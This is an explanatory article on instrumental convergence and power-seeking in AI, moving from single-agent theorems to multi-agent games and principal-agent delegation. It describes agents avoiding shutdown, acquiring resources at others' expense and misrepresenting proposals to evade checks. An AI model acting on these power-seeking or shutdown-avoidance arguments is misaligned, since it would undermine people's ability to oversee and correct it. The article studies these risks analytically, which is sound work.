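# Do single-agent arguments about instrumental goals hold when several agents have different goals?

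## What do the single-agent arguments about instrumental goals say?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a terminal one. For example, a person who wants to win chess tournaments and a person who wants to found a hospital are both more likely to succeed if they stay alive and have money. The idea comes up mostly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody can be sure in advance what goals a very capable AI system will have, so a prediction that holds for nearly any goal would be useful.

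Most work on the claim considers one agent alone in its environment. Real agents share their environment with people, firms, states and other AI systems, which have their own goals and can change their plans when others change theirs. The single-agent conclusions may not hold in that setting, and some are weaker than their reputation suggests even for a single agent.

### Bostrom's five goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the usual statement of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that certain instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of getting what it ultimately wants across a wide range of terminal goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) made an earlier version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He described self-protection and resource acquisition as "drives", which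 are tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Bostrom's list has five entries:

- Survival. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being there. This holds even if the agent places no value on its own existence.
- Keeping its terminal goals. An agent that will want something else next year will not spend next year working for what it wants now, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom allows exceptions, some of which arise only when others can observe the agent's goals or care about them.
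- Better cognition. Better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
- Better technology. More efficient methods turn the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- Resources. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

Bostrom regards goal preservation as more basic than self-preservation for software. A program that can copy itself or switch bodies has little need to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals continues to exist.

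Resource acquisition, the last goal on Bostrom's list, is the one that worries people. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check the count, then to check the check, and that it has no reason to stop if nothing else needs its attention. But this holds only if the extra resources take little effort to get. An agent that can't expand easily may find that expanding isn't worth the effort, just as one with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom's strongest cases concern a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. He concedes that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents competing with others of similar power (a latecomer might find everything already taken), and that strategic considerations could qualify the whole list in ways nobody yet understood.

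### Putting a number on power

Bostrom's argument is informal and doesn't specify how to count goals or compare the usefulness of two situations. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a quantity that one can calculate.

Their setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards). The world is in one of finitely many states. The agent picks an action, and a transition rule determines the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function represents the agent's terminal goal by assigning each state a number for how good it is for the agent. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The model also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies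 a reward's value once for each step of delay. A reward of 1 two steps away counts for 0.25 now if γ = 0.5, and about 0.98 if γ = 0.99.

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state (in capitals, to separate it from the everyday word) as the normalised future value an agent can expect from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

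Here s is the state, R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, and V(s, R) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the starting state, which the agent did nothing to bring about. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ puts POWER on the same scale as the reward of a single state.

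Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of k outcomes and then stays there forever. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the best outcome, so its POWER is the expected maximum of k draws. The probability that all k draws fall below x is x^k, so the expected maximum is the integral of 1 − x^k from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two, 3/4 with three, and 10/11 with ten. An extra option never hurts, because the agent can ignore it, but each adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6 and the eleventh adds 1/132. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula because every outcome is one step away.

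### What Turner and colleagues proved

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. For example, if the distribution contains only one reward function, and it rewards being switched off, the switched-off state has the most POWER. So the definition alone does not establish that survival or open options are useful for *most* goals, and the theorem has to define "most".

The argument works by relabelling states. Shuffling which states get which rewards turns any reward function into another that is equally complex. Suppose the agent's possible futures from state A include a copy of its possible futures from state B, once some states are renamed by swapping them in pairs. Applying the same swaps to any reward function that makes B better than A then produces one that makes A better than B. So B can't be better under more of the shuffled reward functions than A is. Turner and colleagues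 prove this for POWER at every discount factor and for every bounded distribution of reward functions, including a distribution that contains just one.

The result for actions requires further assumptions. Suppose one action opens up a set of futures that contains a renamed copy of what the other opens up. The first action is then optimal for at least as many shuffles as the second, provided that the agent can reach the two regions concerned only by taking one of those actions. For the first action also to lead to more POWER, the agent must be unable to return to the starting point after taking the second. The theorem therefore best fits choices between separate paths that are hard to undo.

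Shutdown is the extreme case, because in many models it is a single state that leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues show that, for an agent that cares only about its average reward over the long run, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because the agent could end up in many other states and one of them is usually better. Their example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If we replace the usual score with arbitrary rewards for the game's states, walking into a ghost will still usually be a mistake, because "game over" is only one state and staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach.

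The proofs apply only to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments that have the required symmetry. Turner and colleagues point out that real tasks are often only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal, and they say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also show that optimality does not by definition imply seeking POWER. In a small environment with uniform random rewards, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 because the state with more POWER is a detour for most of the goals an agent might have.

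### Junctions and centres

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER in gridworlds, which are small maps of square cells where an agent moves one cell at a time or stays still. The rewards were again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent followed the optimal policy for each sampled reward function.

On a 3×3 grid, the centre has the most POWER. It has more neighbours than any other cell, and every cell is within two steps of it, while an agent in one corner needs four steps to reach the opposite corner. In a maze, which cells have the most POWER depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a low discount factor, POWER is about equally high at every junction, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Junctions differ more when the discount factor is high. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. From one, the agent may need at least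 10 steps to reach the best cell, while from the other it can reach any cell within 7 steps. With a high discount factor, POWER peaks around positions like the second, near the middle of the maze. As the discount factor rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the peaks shift gradually from scattered junctions to a few central cells. The same pattern appeared on an irregular map of 220 cells.

These are statements about relative POWER. In absolute terms, position matters less to a far-sighted agent on such a map. On the 3×3 grid, an agent that looks only one step ahead can choose from three cells in a corner, counting its own, and five at the centre, so the formula gives it a POWER of 3/4 in a corner and 5/6 at the centre. As γ approaches 1, both values approach 9/10, because a patient agent can walk to the best of the nine cells from anywhere and the delay barely matters to it. Turner and colleagues show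 more generally that when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. A shutdown state, by contrast, has a POWER of 1/2 whatever the discount factor. A patient agent acting alone therefore gains little from being in a central cell, but can lose much more by taking a step it cannot reverse.

Harris suspected that far-sighted agents might come into conflict because POWER was concentrated in a few cells, which they would all value. With only one agent on the map, Harris couldn't test this.

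### How much the single-agent claim predicts

Some recent critics examine how much the argument establishes even for a single agent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) accepts that the argument contains some truth and tries to find out how much. He models an agent working through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility (the average of its utility over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and its utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance. On his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes.

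If one position lets an agent achieve everything that another does, and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. This covers survival fairly well, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the result it would get if it were destroyed, while a destroyed agent has no other option. But real choices seldom have this form, because most options close off something that the alternative leaves open. For those cases, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what a random agent will tend to choose.

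His proof compares two options. With ten outcomes, for example, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and face an even lottery over the other nine. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one terrible (utility 0) prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which option confers more power therefore depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please, and ignorance about their goals does not settle that. POWER assigns every state a number, but only after a distribution of reward functions has been fixed.

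Tarsney thinks the argument is most predictive when an agent has a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain, because such power is better than nearly every alternative for nearly every goal. He expects the convergence of instrumental goals to be of relatively little use for predicting behaviour in a crowded world of agents with different goals, where even the strongest cannot hope for anything like that power and trying to get it is risky.

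In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes a different step, Bostrom's inference that many agents will pursue certain things because those things would help with many goals. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but denies that he would therefore rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

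The bank robbery example doesn't quite work as an objection to the formal theorem, because the theorem's reward function is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, so an optimal policy has already weighed them. Thorstad's other objections are stronger. One is about how the theorem counts states. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large, closed network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering the network and staying there. Either this is an easy way to stop agents from resisting shutdown, or a sophisticated agent would treat the whole network much like shutdown, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want.

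He also denies that counting shuffled reward functions shows which goals an agent is likely to have. Some ways of shuffling a decent person's values would favor robbing an old lady over helping her across the street, but the person didn't avoid those values by luck, because neither upbringing nor training picks goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards and that some shuffles are likelier than others in practice. Their theorem is best read as a result about how many goals a given option is useful for. Using it to forecast an agent's behavior takes further premises about where the agent's goals come from. Tarsney adds that the forecast would be alarming even if it gave only a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power.

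### The fixed environment

The theorem and the gridworld results also assume that the transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action, without using the agent's reward function or policy. Neither philosopher focuses his criticism on this assumption. When Turner and colleagues average over reward functions or shuffle them, the agent's goal changes from one calculation to the next, but everything outside the agent follows the same rule.

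Such an environment can include things that react to the agent. The ghosts in Pac-Man chase the player, and the model can represent them as long as their behavior depends only on the state of the game. It cannot represent a ghost that works out which corner this particular player is heading for and gets there first. Once something outside the agent adapts in that way, a change in the agent's goal or policy can change the environment too, so comparing shuffled reward functions no longer holds the environment fixed. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. Tarsney leaves the same question open, with the example of friends so deferential that each could dictate the toppings on a shared pizza. They all have absolute power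 over the order at once, until two of them want different things and neither will give way.

In game theory, a common-payoff game is one in which all players receive the same reward, as when two movers are paid jointly for getting a piano upstairs. In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is always matched by the others' loss, as when two heirs divide a fixed estate. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both want the sale to go through but disagree about the price. Because the best policy for one player depends on what the others do, the optimal policy is usually replaced by the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. A single agent's optimal policies all earn it the same reward, but a game can have several equilibria, and a player's reward can differ greatly between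 them.

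## Does having more options still mean having more power when another agent can respond?

POWER is the best value an agent can achieve from a state, averaged over many possible goals. For a single agent, that best value is a definite number because everything outside the agent follows a fixed rule. With a second agent, there may be no definite best value. Suppose a house is worth $200,000 to its owner and $250,000 to the only interested buyer. The most the owner can get depends on what the buyer will pay, which depends on what the buyer expects the owner to accept.

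Even if the owner and the buyer reach a Nash equilibrium, the owner's gain could be anything from nothing to $50,000. If each writes down a price and the sale goes through only when the prices match, any price between $200,000 and $250,000 is an equilibrium, because whoever changes their price alone loses the sale.

### Holding the other players' strategies fixed

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos and Turner (2021) make the other players' strategies an input to the definition of POWER. Turner is the lead author of the single-agent theorem, and the two published this work on the forum LessWrong under the usernames midco and TurnTrout. In their example, a person on a team project may want the result to be polished, to be quick, or to feature a particular idea. The person's POWER is highest if the teammates do whatever the person asks and lowest if they sabotage every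 request. Real teammates usually fall somewhere in between because they have their own aims for the project.

The formal setting is a Bayesian game, which is a game where players can be unsure about each other's goals. Each player i first receives a type tᵢ, which determines its reward function. All players know the probabilities of the types. They then choose their actions at the same time, and each player's reward depends on its own type and on everyone's actions. A strategy assigns an action, or a random mixture of actions, to each type a player might have. The symbol σ stands for the strategies of all the players together, and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i. Stavrianos and Turner define

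POWER(i, σ) = average over tᵢ of [max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

where fᵢ is the reward that player i expects from action aᵢ, given its type and the other players' strategies. In words, a player's POWER is the most it could expect to get, averaged over the goals it might have, if everyone else kept to their current strategies.

A player's own strategy does not appear on the right-hand side, so how well they play doesn't affect their POWER. If the other players don't change what they do, an extra action can't lower it either, because the player can leave that action unused. An extra action can therefore lower a player's POWER only by changing σ₋ᵢ, the other players' strategies. The formula doesn't predict that change, so anyone using it must work out separately how the others will behave before and after the action is added.

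Power is harder to measure when other agents can respond than in the single-agent case. One can either assume equilibrium play or model how people actually behave. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes the second approach. It measures people's power over many possible goals and accounts for their bounded rationality and social norms. Stavrianos and Turner's definition of power covers only a single round of simultaneous moves. They planned to extend it to sequences of moves, and Harris later used a sequential version for the special case of a human and an AI that learns much faster.

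### What the players' POWER adds up to

Stavrianos and Turner prove that when the players' rewards add up to a constant c in every outcome, their POWER, as the paper defines it, adds up to at least c whatever strategies they use. The total is exactly c if and only if those strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. Let Uᵢ(σ) be the reward that player i actually expects when everyone, including player i, follows σ. Whatever action or mixture of actions player i's strategy prescribes for a type, it can't do better than the best single action for that type. So POWER(i, σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ) for every player, and adding up over the players gives

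sum of POWER(i, σ) ≥ sum of Uᵢ(σ) = c.

The last step holds because the rewards add up to c in every outcome, and so also on average. The two sums are equal only when POWER(i, σ) = Uᵢ(σ) for every player. Every player is then making a best response for each goal it might have, so σ is a Nash equilibrium of the Bayesian game.

A player's POWER exceeds its actual expected reward by what it could gain from switching to its best response while the others keep their strategies. The proof also shows that the sum of POWER exceeds c by the total of these possible gains.

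In matching pennies, the simplest illustration, two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the first player gets 1 and the second gets −1. If they differ, the payoffs are reversed, so c = 0. If both players always show heads, the first gets 1 by staying with heads and the second could get 1 by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both instead choose heads or tails with equal probability, every choice gives an expected reward of 0, and the sum is 0. In this game, a player's POWER measures how predictable the opponent is. Against an opponent who shows heads with probability p, it is |2p − 1|, which is 1/2 if the opponent shows heads three-quarters of the time.

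Stavrianos and Turner treat the theorem as a first case of what they call power-scarcity, the idea that in games with several agents, one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. They also connect it with the earlier, informal catastrophic convergence conjecture, which they summarise as the intuition that most agents will fight over resources once they are advanced enough. On this view, as agents get smarter and stop missing opportunities, play moves towards equilibrium and POWER becomes scarce.

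The theorem supports only part of this. At an equilibrium, no player has POWER that rests on another's mistakes, but total POWER need not fall steadily as players improve. Suppose the first player in matching pennies mixes evenly while the second shows heads 60% of the time. The first player's POWER is 0.2 and the second's is 0. The first then notices the bias and always shows heads, which raises its expected reward from 0 to 0.2. This makes it completely predictable, so the second player's POWER rises to 1 and the total rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The theorem also assumes that the rewards add up to a constant, which already puts the players in conflict, so it can't show that agents with unrelated goals will come into conflict. When a commenter asked whether power-scarcity holds in other games, Stavrianos called it a conjecture.

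Another commenter, adamShimi, thought the result was rather obvious, because if someone plays a constant-sum game better, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had expected the players' POWER to add up to the same constant under any strategies, and that he hadn't believed the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. He was excited about proving an intuition about conflict with the same notion of POWER as in the single-agent results. On rereading, adamShimi realised that POWER did not measure whether a player will win. When both players of matching pennies always show heads, each has a POWER of 1, although only one of them can win.

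Daniel Kokotajlo, also in the comments, was uneasy that, on this definition, the players collectively have more POWER the worse they play, even though they can't all benefit from playing badly in a zero-sum game. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading because the shares always add up to the same amount, while total POWER varies. The share would also be undefined at the equilibrium of matching pennies, where the total is 0. Kokotajlo's worry is still a good reason not to treat POWER away from equilibrium as a measure of how strong a player's position is, since the opponent may correct its mistake before the player can exploit it.

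When Turner republished Stavrianos's post on his own website, he added a warning that the post treats reward functions as specifying goals. Turner now considers that a misconception about trained AI systems, because reward signals shape a system during training but needn't become its goal. This doesn't affect the proof, whose reward functions describe what the players want. But applying the proof to a particular AI system would require knowing the system's goals, not just its training signal.

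### Opposed interests and shared interests

The POWER formula doesn't specify how other agents will respond when a player gains a new option. In a two-player constant-sum game, the other player's response can't make the option harmful. The new option can't lower the largest expected reward the player can guarantee, because the player can still use the strategy that secured it. That guarantee already allows for the most damaging response.

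In any game, a new option can't lower the reward a player can guarantee. In two-player constant-sum games, unlike games in general, this guarantee is also what the player gets in equilibrium. This follows from the minimax theorem, which Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) recall in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. The theorem states that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the most one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them. A player therefore doesn't have to accept less than this amount and can't expect more against a competent opponent, so a new option can't lower the player's equilibrium reward.

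A new option can raise the expected payoff a player can guarantee itself, even when an opponent can respond. Suppose the first player in matching pennies gets a third choice that wins 1 against heads and draws against tails. If the player makes this choice two-thirds of the time and shows tails otherwise, it expects 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 against heads and 0 + 1/3 = 1/3 against tails. Its guaranteed payoff rises from 0 to 1/3, and the opponent's falls from 0 to −1/3. Each player therefore has a reason to widen its own options and narrow the other's, much as the single-agent argument suggests. With more players, equilibrium rewards can be lower than that argument suggests. In a three-way duel, for example, the other two players may both shoot at the best shot first.

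Hughes and colleagues point out that zero-sum games are rare. They generated 1,000 two-player games with two actions each and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and few were close to constant-sum. Random payoffs are weak evidence of how often real interests are opposed, but we still shouldn't assume by default that a result applies if it requires payoffs to cancel exactly or nearly so.

In a common-payoff game, a new option can't lower the best joint result, because the players can still choose whatever combination of actions was best before. The best available combination is also an equilibrium, since no player can raise the shared reward above its maximum by changing its own action. But the players may fail to find it. Suppose two friends want to meet, can't contact each other, and both know of only one café, so they both go there and meet. If an equally good café opens and each friend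 picks between the two at random, they meet only half the time, so the extra option leaves them worse off. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium, because neither friend can improve the odds alone.

Stavrianos and Turner suspect that when all players have identical rewards, their POWER adds up to the sum of the best that each could have. In this example, if a meeting is worth 1, that sum is 2. But when each friend chooses at random, the other can expect only 1/2 from either café, so their POWER adds up to 1. The suggestion therefore holds only if the players also coordinate on the best outcome.

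How a team distributes its options also matters if a member might fail or turn hostile. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) argue that training cooperating agents only for task reward can concentrate power, so that one agent's failure or hostility ruins the reward for all. They propose penalising this concentration during training.

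### How an extra option can hurt

In a mixed-motive game, an extra option can leave a player worse off even when everyone reasons perfectly. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or drives straight. In each cell below, the first driver's payoff comes first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
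| First driver goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver would most like to go straight while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. The game has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and a third in which both choose at random. If the other driver swerves with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p for swerving and 4p for going straight. These are equal when p = 1/2, so in this third equilibrium each driver swerves half the time and has an expected payoff of 2, and they crash in a quarter of their encounters.

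Now suppose the first driver locks the steering wheel in full view of the second. The second driver can then choose only between swerving, for a payoff of 1, and crashing, for 0, so the second driver swerves and the first gets 4. Giving up an option has doubled the first driver's expected payoff compared with the random equilibrium. Conversely, repairing a wheel that everyone knew was locked would lower the first driver's expected payoff from 4 to 2 if the two drivers then settled into the random equilibrium. The single-agent argument implies that the repair could only help, because the repaired car can do everything the locked one can and more.

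Game theorists call the driver's move a commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action in a way that others can see. If the first driver locks the wheel secretly, the second still swerves half the time, and the first expects 4 × 1/2 = 2, as before. The whole gain from locking it visibly therefore comes from the change in the second driver's behaviour. An extra option is harmless to a single agent who can ignore it. In Chicken, the second driver must also believe that the first will ignore the option to swerve. This is hard to believe while the first driver's wheel still works, because swerving is the first driver's better choice if the second goes straight.

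Locking the wheel reduces the payoff a driver can guarantee from 1, by swerving, to 0. Yet once the second driver has adjusted, the first driver's POWER, as Stavrianos and Turner define it, rises from 2 to 4. In a two-player constant-sum game, the guaranteed payoff and the equilibrium payoff can't differ in this way, so a commitment of this kind has no use there.

One could rescue the single-agent claim by counting the ability to commit as an option. A driver who can lock the wheel and prove it has one more option, and benefits from it if the other driver can't do the same. But we can no longer use the rule that more options are better to decide which position to prefer, since this option is valuable only because it removes another. And if both drivers lock their wheels at once, both get 0. In the comments, Turner mentions Chicken as a kind of power that his and Stavrianos's definition leaves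 out. If one driver is convinced that the other will tear off the steering wheel, the other has in effect moved first, even if neither has touched a wheel yet.

Extra options are not bad in general. Locking the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it in time and prefers to give way. Against a driver who would rather crash than swerve, it is better to be able to steer.

### How information can hurt

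Better information is on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, and a single agent has the same reason to want it as to want more options. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, explain that more information can't hurt a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it. They extend an earlier theorem to show that, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, it also can't hurt a player in a two-player zero-sum game.

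Shared interests also make it safe to have more information. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which everyone benefits from more information. In these games, once the players have the additional information, only one combination of payoffs can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. Common-payoff games meet this condition because the players rank all outcomes the same way. As with the cafés, the information improves what the players can achieve together, but they still have to coordinate.

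Outside these cases, information can hurt some or all of the players. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example, which they credit to Bassan and colleagues. A card is red or black with equal probability. The first player guesses its colour aloud, and then the second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

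When neither player has seen the card, the second does best to name the opposite colour, because an even chance of $6 is worth $3 on average and copying brings a certain $2. The first player also expects $3. If the first player has seen the card and the second knows it, each gets only $2. When the first names the true colour, the second copies it, because contradicting it would bring nothing. Lying wouldn't help the first player, because the second would copy the lie and the payoffs would be the same. Both players therefore expect $1 less because the first knows more.

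The outcome depends on who has seen the card and on what the other player knows about it:

| Who has seen the card | First player expects | Second player expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| The first, and the second knows | $2 | $2 |
| The first, and the second doesn't suspect it | $6 | $0 |
| The second | $1 | $4 |
| Both, and each knows | $2 | $2 |

Information doesn't harm the second player in the same way, because the second player guesses last and nobody can react to what the guess reveals. If only the second player knows the card's colour, the second player always names it correctly. The first player is right half the time, so the second player gets $2 half the time and $6 the other half, an average of $4.

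Someone outside a game can also have power over it by controlling what the players know. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study which outcomes an outsider, whom they call the maven, can bring about by passing on information that matters to the players. In the card game, a maven who knows the colour could threaten to announce it to both players. The announcement would leave each with $2 instead of $3, so each should be willing to pay up to $1 to prevent it.

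Seeing a rival's move before choosing one's own can also be a disadvantage. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that this happens in games where moving first is an advantage. In Chicken, for example, if the second driver can see the first driver's choice and still react to it, the first goes straight and the second swerves for a payoff of 1. A second driver who visibly wore a blindfold could expect a payoff of 2 in the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random.

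Bertschinger and colleagues note that information can have negative value even when the game has only one equilibrium before the change and only one after it, so such examples need not depend on comparing a good equilibrium with a bad one. In games played in stages, they count only equilibria that remain equilibria at every later stage. The value can be negative because all the players respond to the change, not just the one who learns something.

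In some games the harm reaches both sides. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses games in which one player can pay for a chance to learn the other's move. In one of them, if the first player is sure to learn the move, the second makes a safe choice that leaves both with 0, which is worse for both than the equilibrium in which the first player knows nothing. The first player would like to commit to ignoring the information so that the second would risk the other choices again.

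A better-informed player can also get a lower payoff than a worse-informed rival. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) shows this for some global games, in which players have imperfect private information about the economic conditions that affect their payoffs. The better-informed player is less uncertain about those conditions, or not uncertain at all, but may be more uncertain about what the other player will do. In some of these games, the better-informed player gets the lower payoff in the only equilibrium.

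In *The positive value of information* (1991), Neyman argues that the classic examples wrongly compare the equilibria of two different games, one in which everybody knows that a player is informed and one in which everybody knows that the player isn't. He instead compares the player's results in both situations within a single larger game, and shows that a player who alone becomes better informed can't be worse off there in equilibrium.

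In the card game, suppose the second player thinks there is a probability q that the first has looked at the card. A first player who has looked names the true colour, and one who hasn't is right half the time, so the guess is wrong with probability (1 − q)/2. Naming the opposite colour earns the second player an average of $6 × (1 − q)/2 = $3(1 − q), while copying earns $2. If q is below 1/3, the second player contradicts the guess, and the first gets $6 after looking or an average of $3 without looking. If q is above 1/3, the second player copies, and the first gets $2 either way. So for any fixed q, looking at the card never lowers the first player's expected payoff.

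The first player can lose money if the second player suspects that it has looked at the card, even if it never has. The first player's payoff drops from $3 to $2 once the second player thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that it has looked. It would therefore pay up to $1 for a way to prove that it hasn't.

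## How does a principal's gain change when an agent with its own goal is added?

A driver in Chicken can't choose whether the other car is on the road. But people often can choose whether to bring in a second agent, for example by hiring an investment manager or switching on an AI system. The principal is the party whose gain we measure and on whose behalf the agent may act. Its gain from the agent is

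gain = (principal's expected value with the agent) − (principal's expected value alone)

The principal's gain is the difference between its results with and without the agent, both measured by the principal's own reward function. If a manager earns a client 7% a year after fees and the client would have earned 5% alone, the client gains two percentage points a year, however much the manager makes from the fees.

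### When the agent chooses instead of the principal

Suppose the principal, acting alone, can bring about either of two outcomes, while an agent can bring about any of nine others. The principal's reward for each outcome is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, as in the earlier calculations of POWER. Without the agent, the principal picks the better of its two outcomes, and its expected reward is 2/3, or about 0.667.

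The agent now chooses in the principal's place. If their goals are identical, the agent picks the best of the nine outcomes for both, so the principal expects 9/10, a gain of 0.233. If their goals are unrelated, the agent's choice is random from the principal's point of view, so the principal expects 1/2, a loss of 0.167. If their goals are opposed, the agent picks the worst outcome for the principal, who expects 1/10, a loss of 0.567.

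The principal loses when the agent's goal is unrelated because outcomes are no longer chosen with the principal's interests in mind, even though the agent isn't working against it. Giving this agent more outcomes to choose from doesn't help the principal, since the agent's favourite is still worth 1/2 to the principal on average. With 99 outcomes instead of nine, the principal would get 0.99 from an agent with an identical goal and 0.01 from one with an opposed goal.

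The principal may not know which kind of agent it has. If the goals are identical with probability p and unrelated otherwise, the principal expects 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p. This equals 0.667 when p is about 0.42, so the principal can gain from an agent that probably doesn't share its goal. If the goals are opposed whenever they aren't identical, the break-even probability rises to about 0.71.

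The break-even probability also depends on how many outcomes the principal can reach on its own. Assume again that an agent that doesn't share the principal's goal has an unrelated one. The break-even probability is then 0.625 if the principal can reach three outcomes alone and 0.83 if it can reach five. If the principal can reach all nine of the agent's outcomes, it expects 0.9 alone and breaks even only at p = 1, because the agent adds no outcomes and any chance that its goal differs lowers what the principal can expect. Giving the agent more outcomes lowers the break-even probability, but for a principal with two outcomes it never falls below 1/3, however many the agent can reach.

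### When the principal can refuse

Suppose instead that the principal keeps its two options and the agent only proposes one of its nine. The principal can see what the proposal is worth and rejects it if one of its own options is better. If the agent's goal is unrelated to the principal's and the agent proposes its favourite, the principal picks the best of three random draws instead of two. The best of three is worth 3/4 on average, so the same agent that lowered the principal's average result by 0.167 now raises it by 0.083.

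| Agent's goal | Agent chooses | Agent proposes and principal can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.900 (gain +0.233) | 0.917 (gain +0.250) |
| Unrelated | 0.500 (gain −0.167) | 0.750 (gain +0.083) |
| Opposed | 0.100 (gain −0.567) | 0.668 (gain +0.002) |

The sign of the gain therefore depends on whether the agent replaces the principal's options or adds to them. No gain in the last column is negative, because the principal can always ignore the proposal.

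This protection fails if the agent interferes with the principal's options. If an agent with an unrelated goal uses up one of the two options while pursuing that goal, the principal chooses between the other and the proposal, and the gain is zero. If it uses up both, the principal has only the proposal and is back to 1/2. Bostrom's argument about resources matters here because an agent could take away the principal's alternatives just by acquiring what it needs for its own goal.

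The principal must also be able to judge the proposal. Suppose the agent can pass off its favourite as excellent whenever the principal fails to check it properly. If the agent's goal is unrelated to the principal's, the principal expects 0.75 if the check works and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it breaks even only if the check works two times out of three. A principal that knows it can't judge proposals should reject them all, which leaves it no worse off than before the agent was added.

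### How a minimum standard changes what the agent proposes

So far the agent has proposed its favourite outcome without considering whether the principal would accept it. An agent that wants its proposal accepted will look for an outcome the principal also likes. If it knows that the principal will accept anything better than the principal's own best option, it proposes its favourite among those outcomes. When the two goals are unrelated, this raises the principal's expected value from 0.75 to 0.826.

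*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies a principal that has no options of its own, such as a regulator deciding whether to approve a merger. The regulator first announces which proposals it will accept. The merging companies then examine n ways of structuring the deal and propose one, which is the only one the regulator sees. If the regulator refuses it, both sides get 0.

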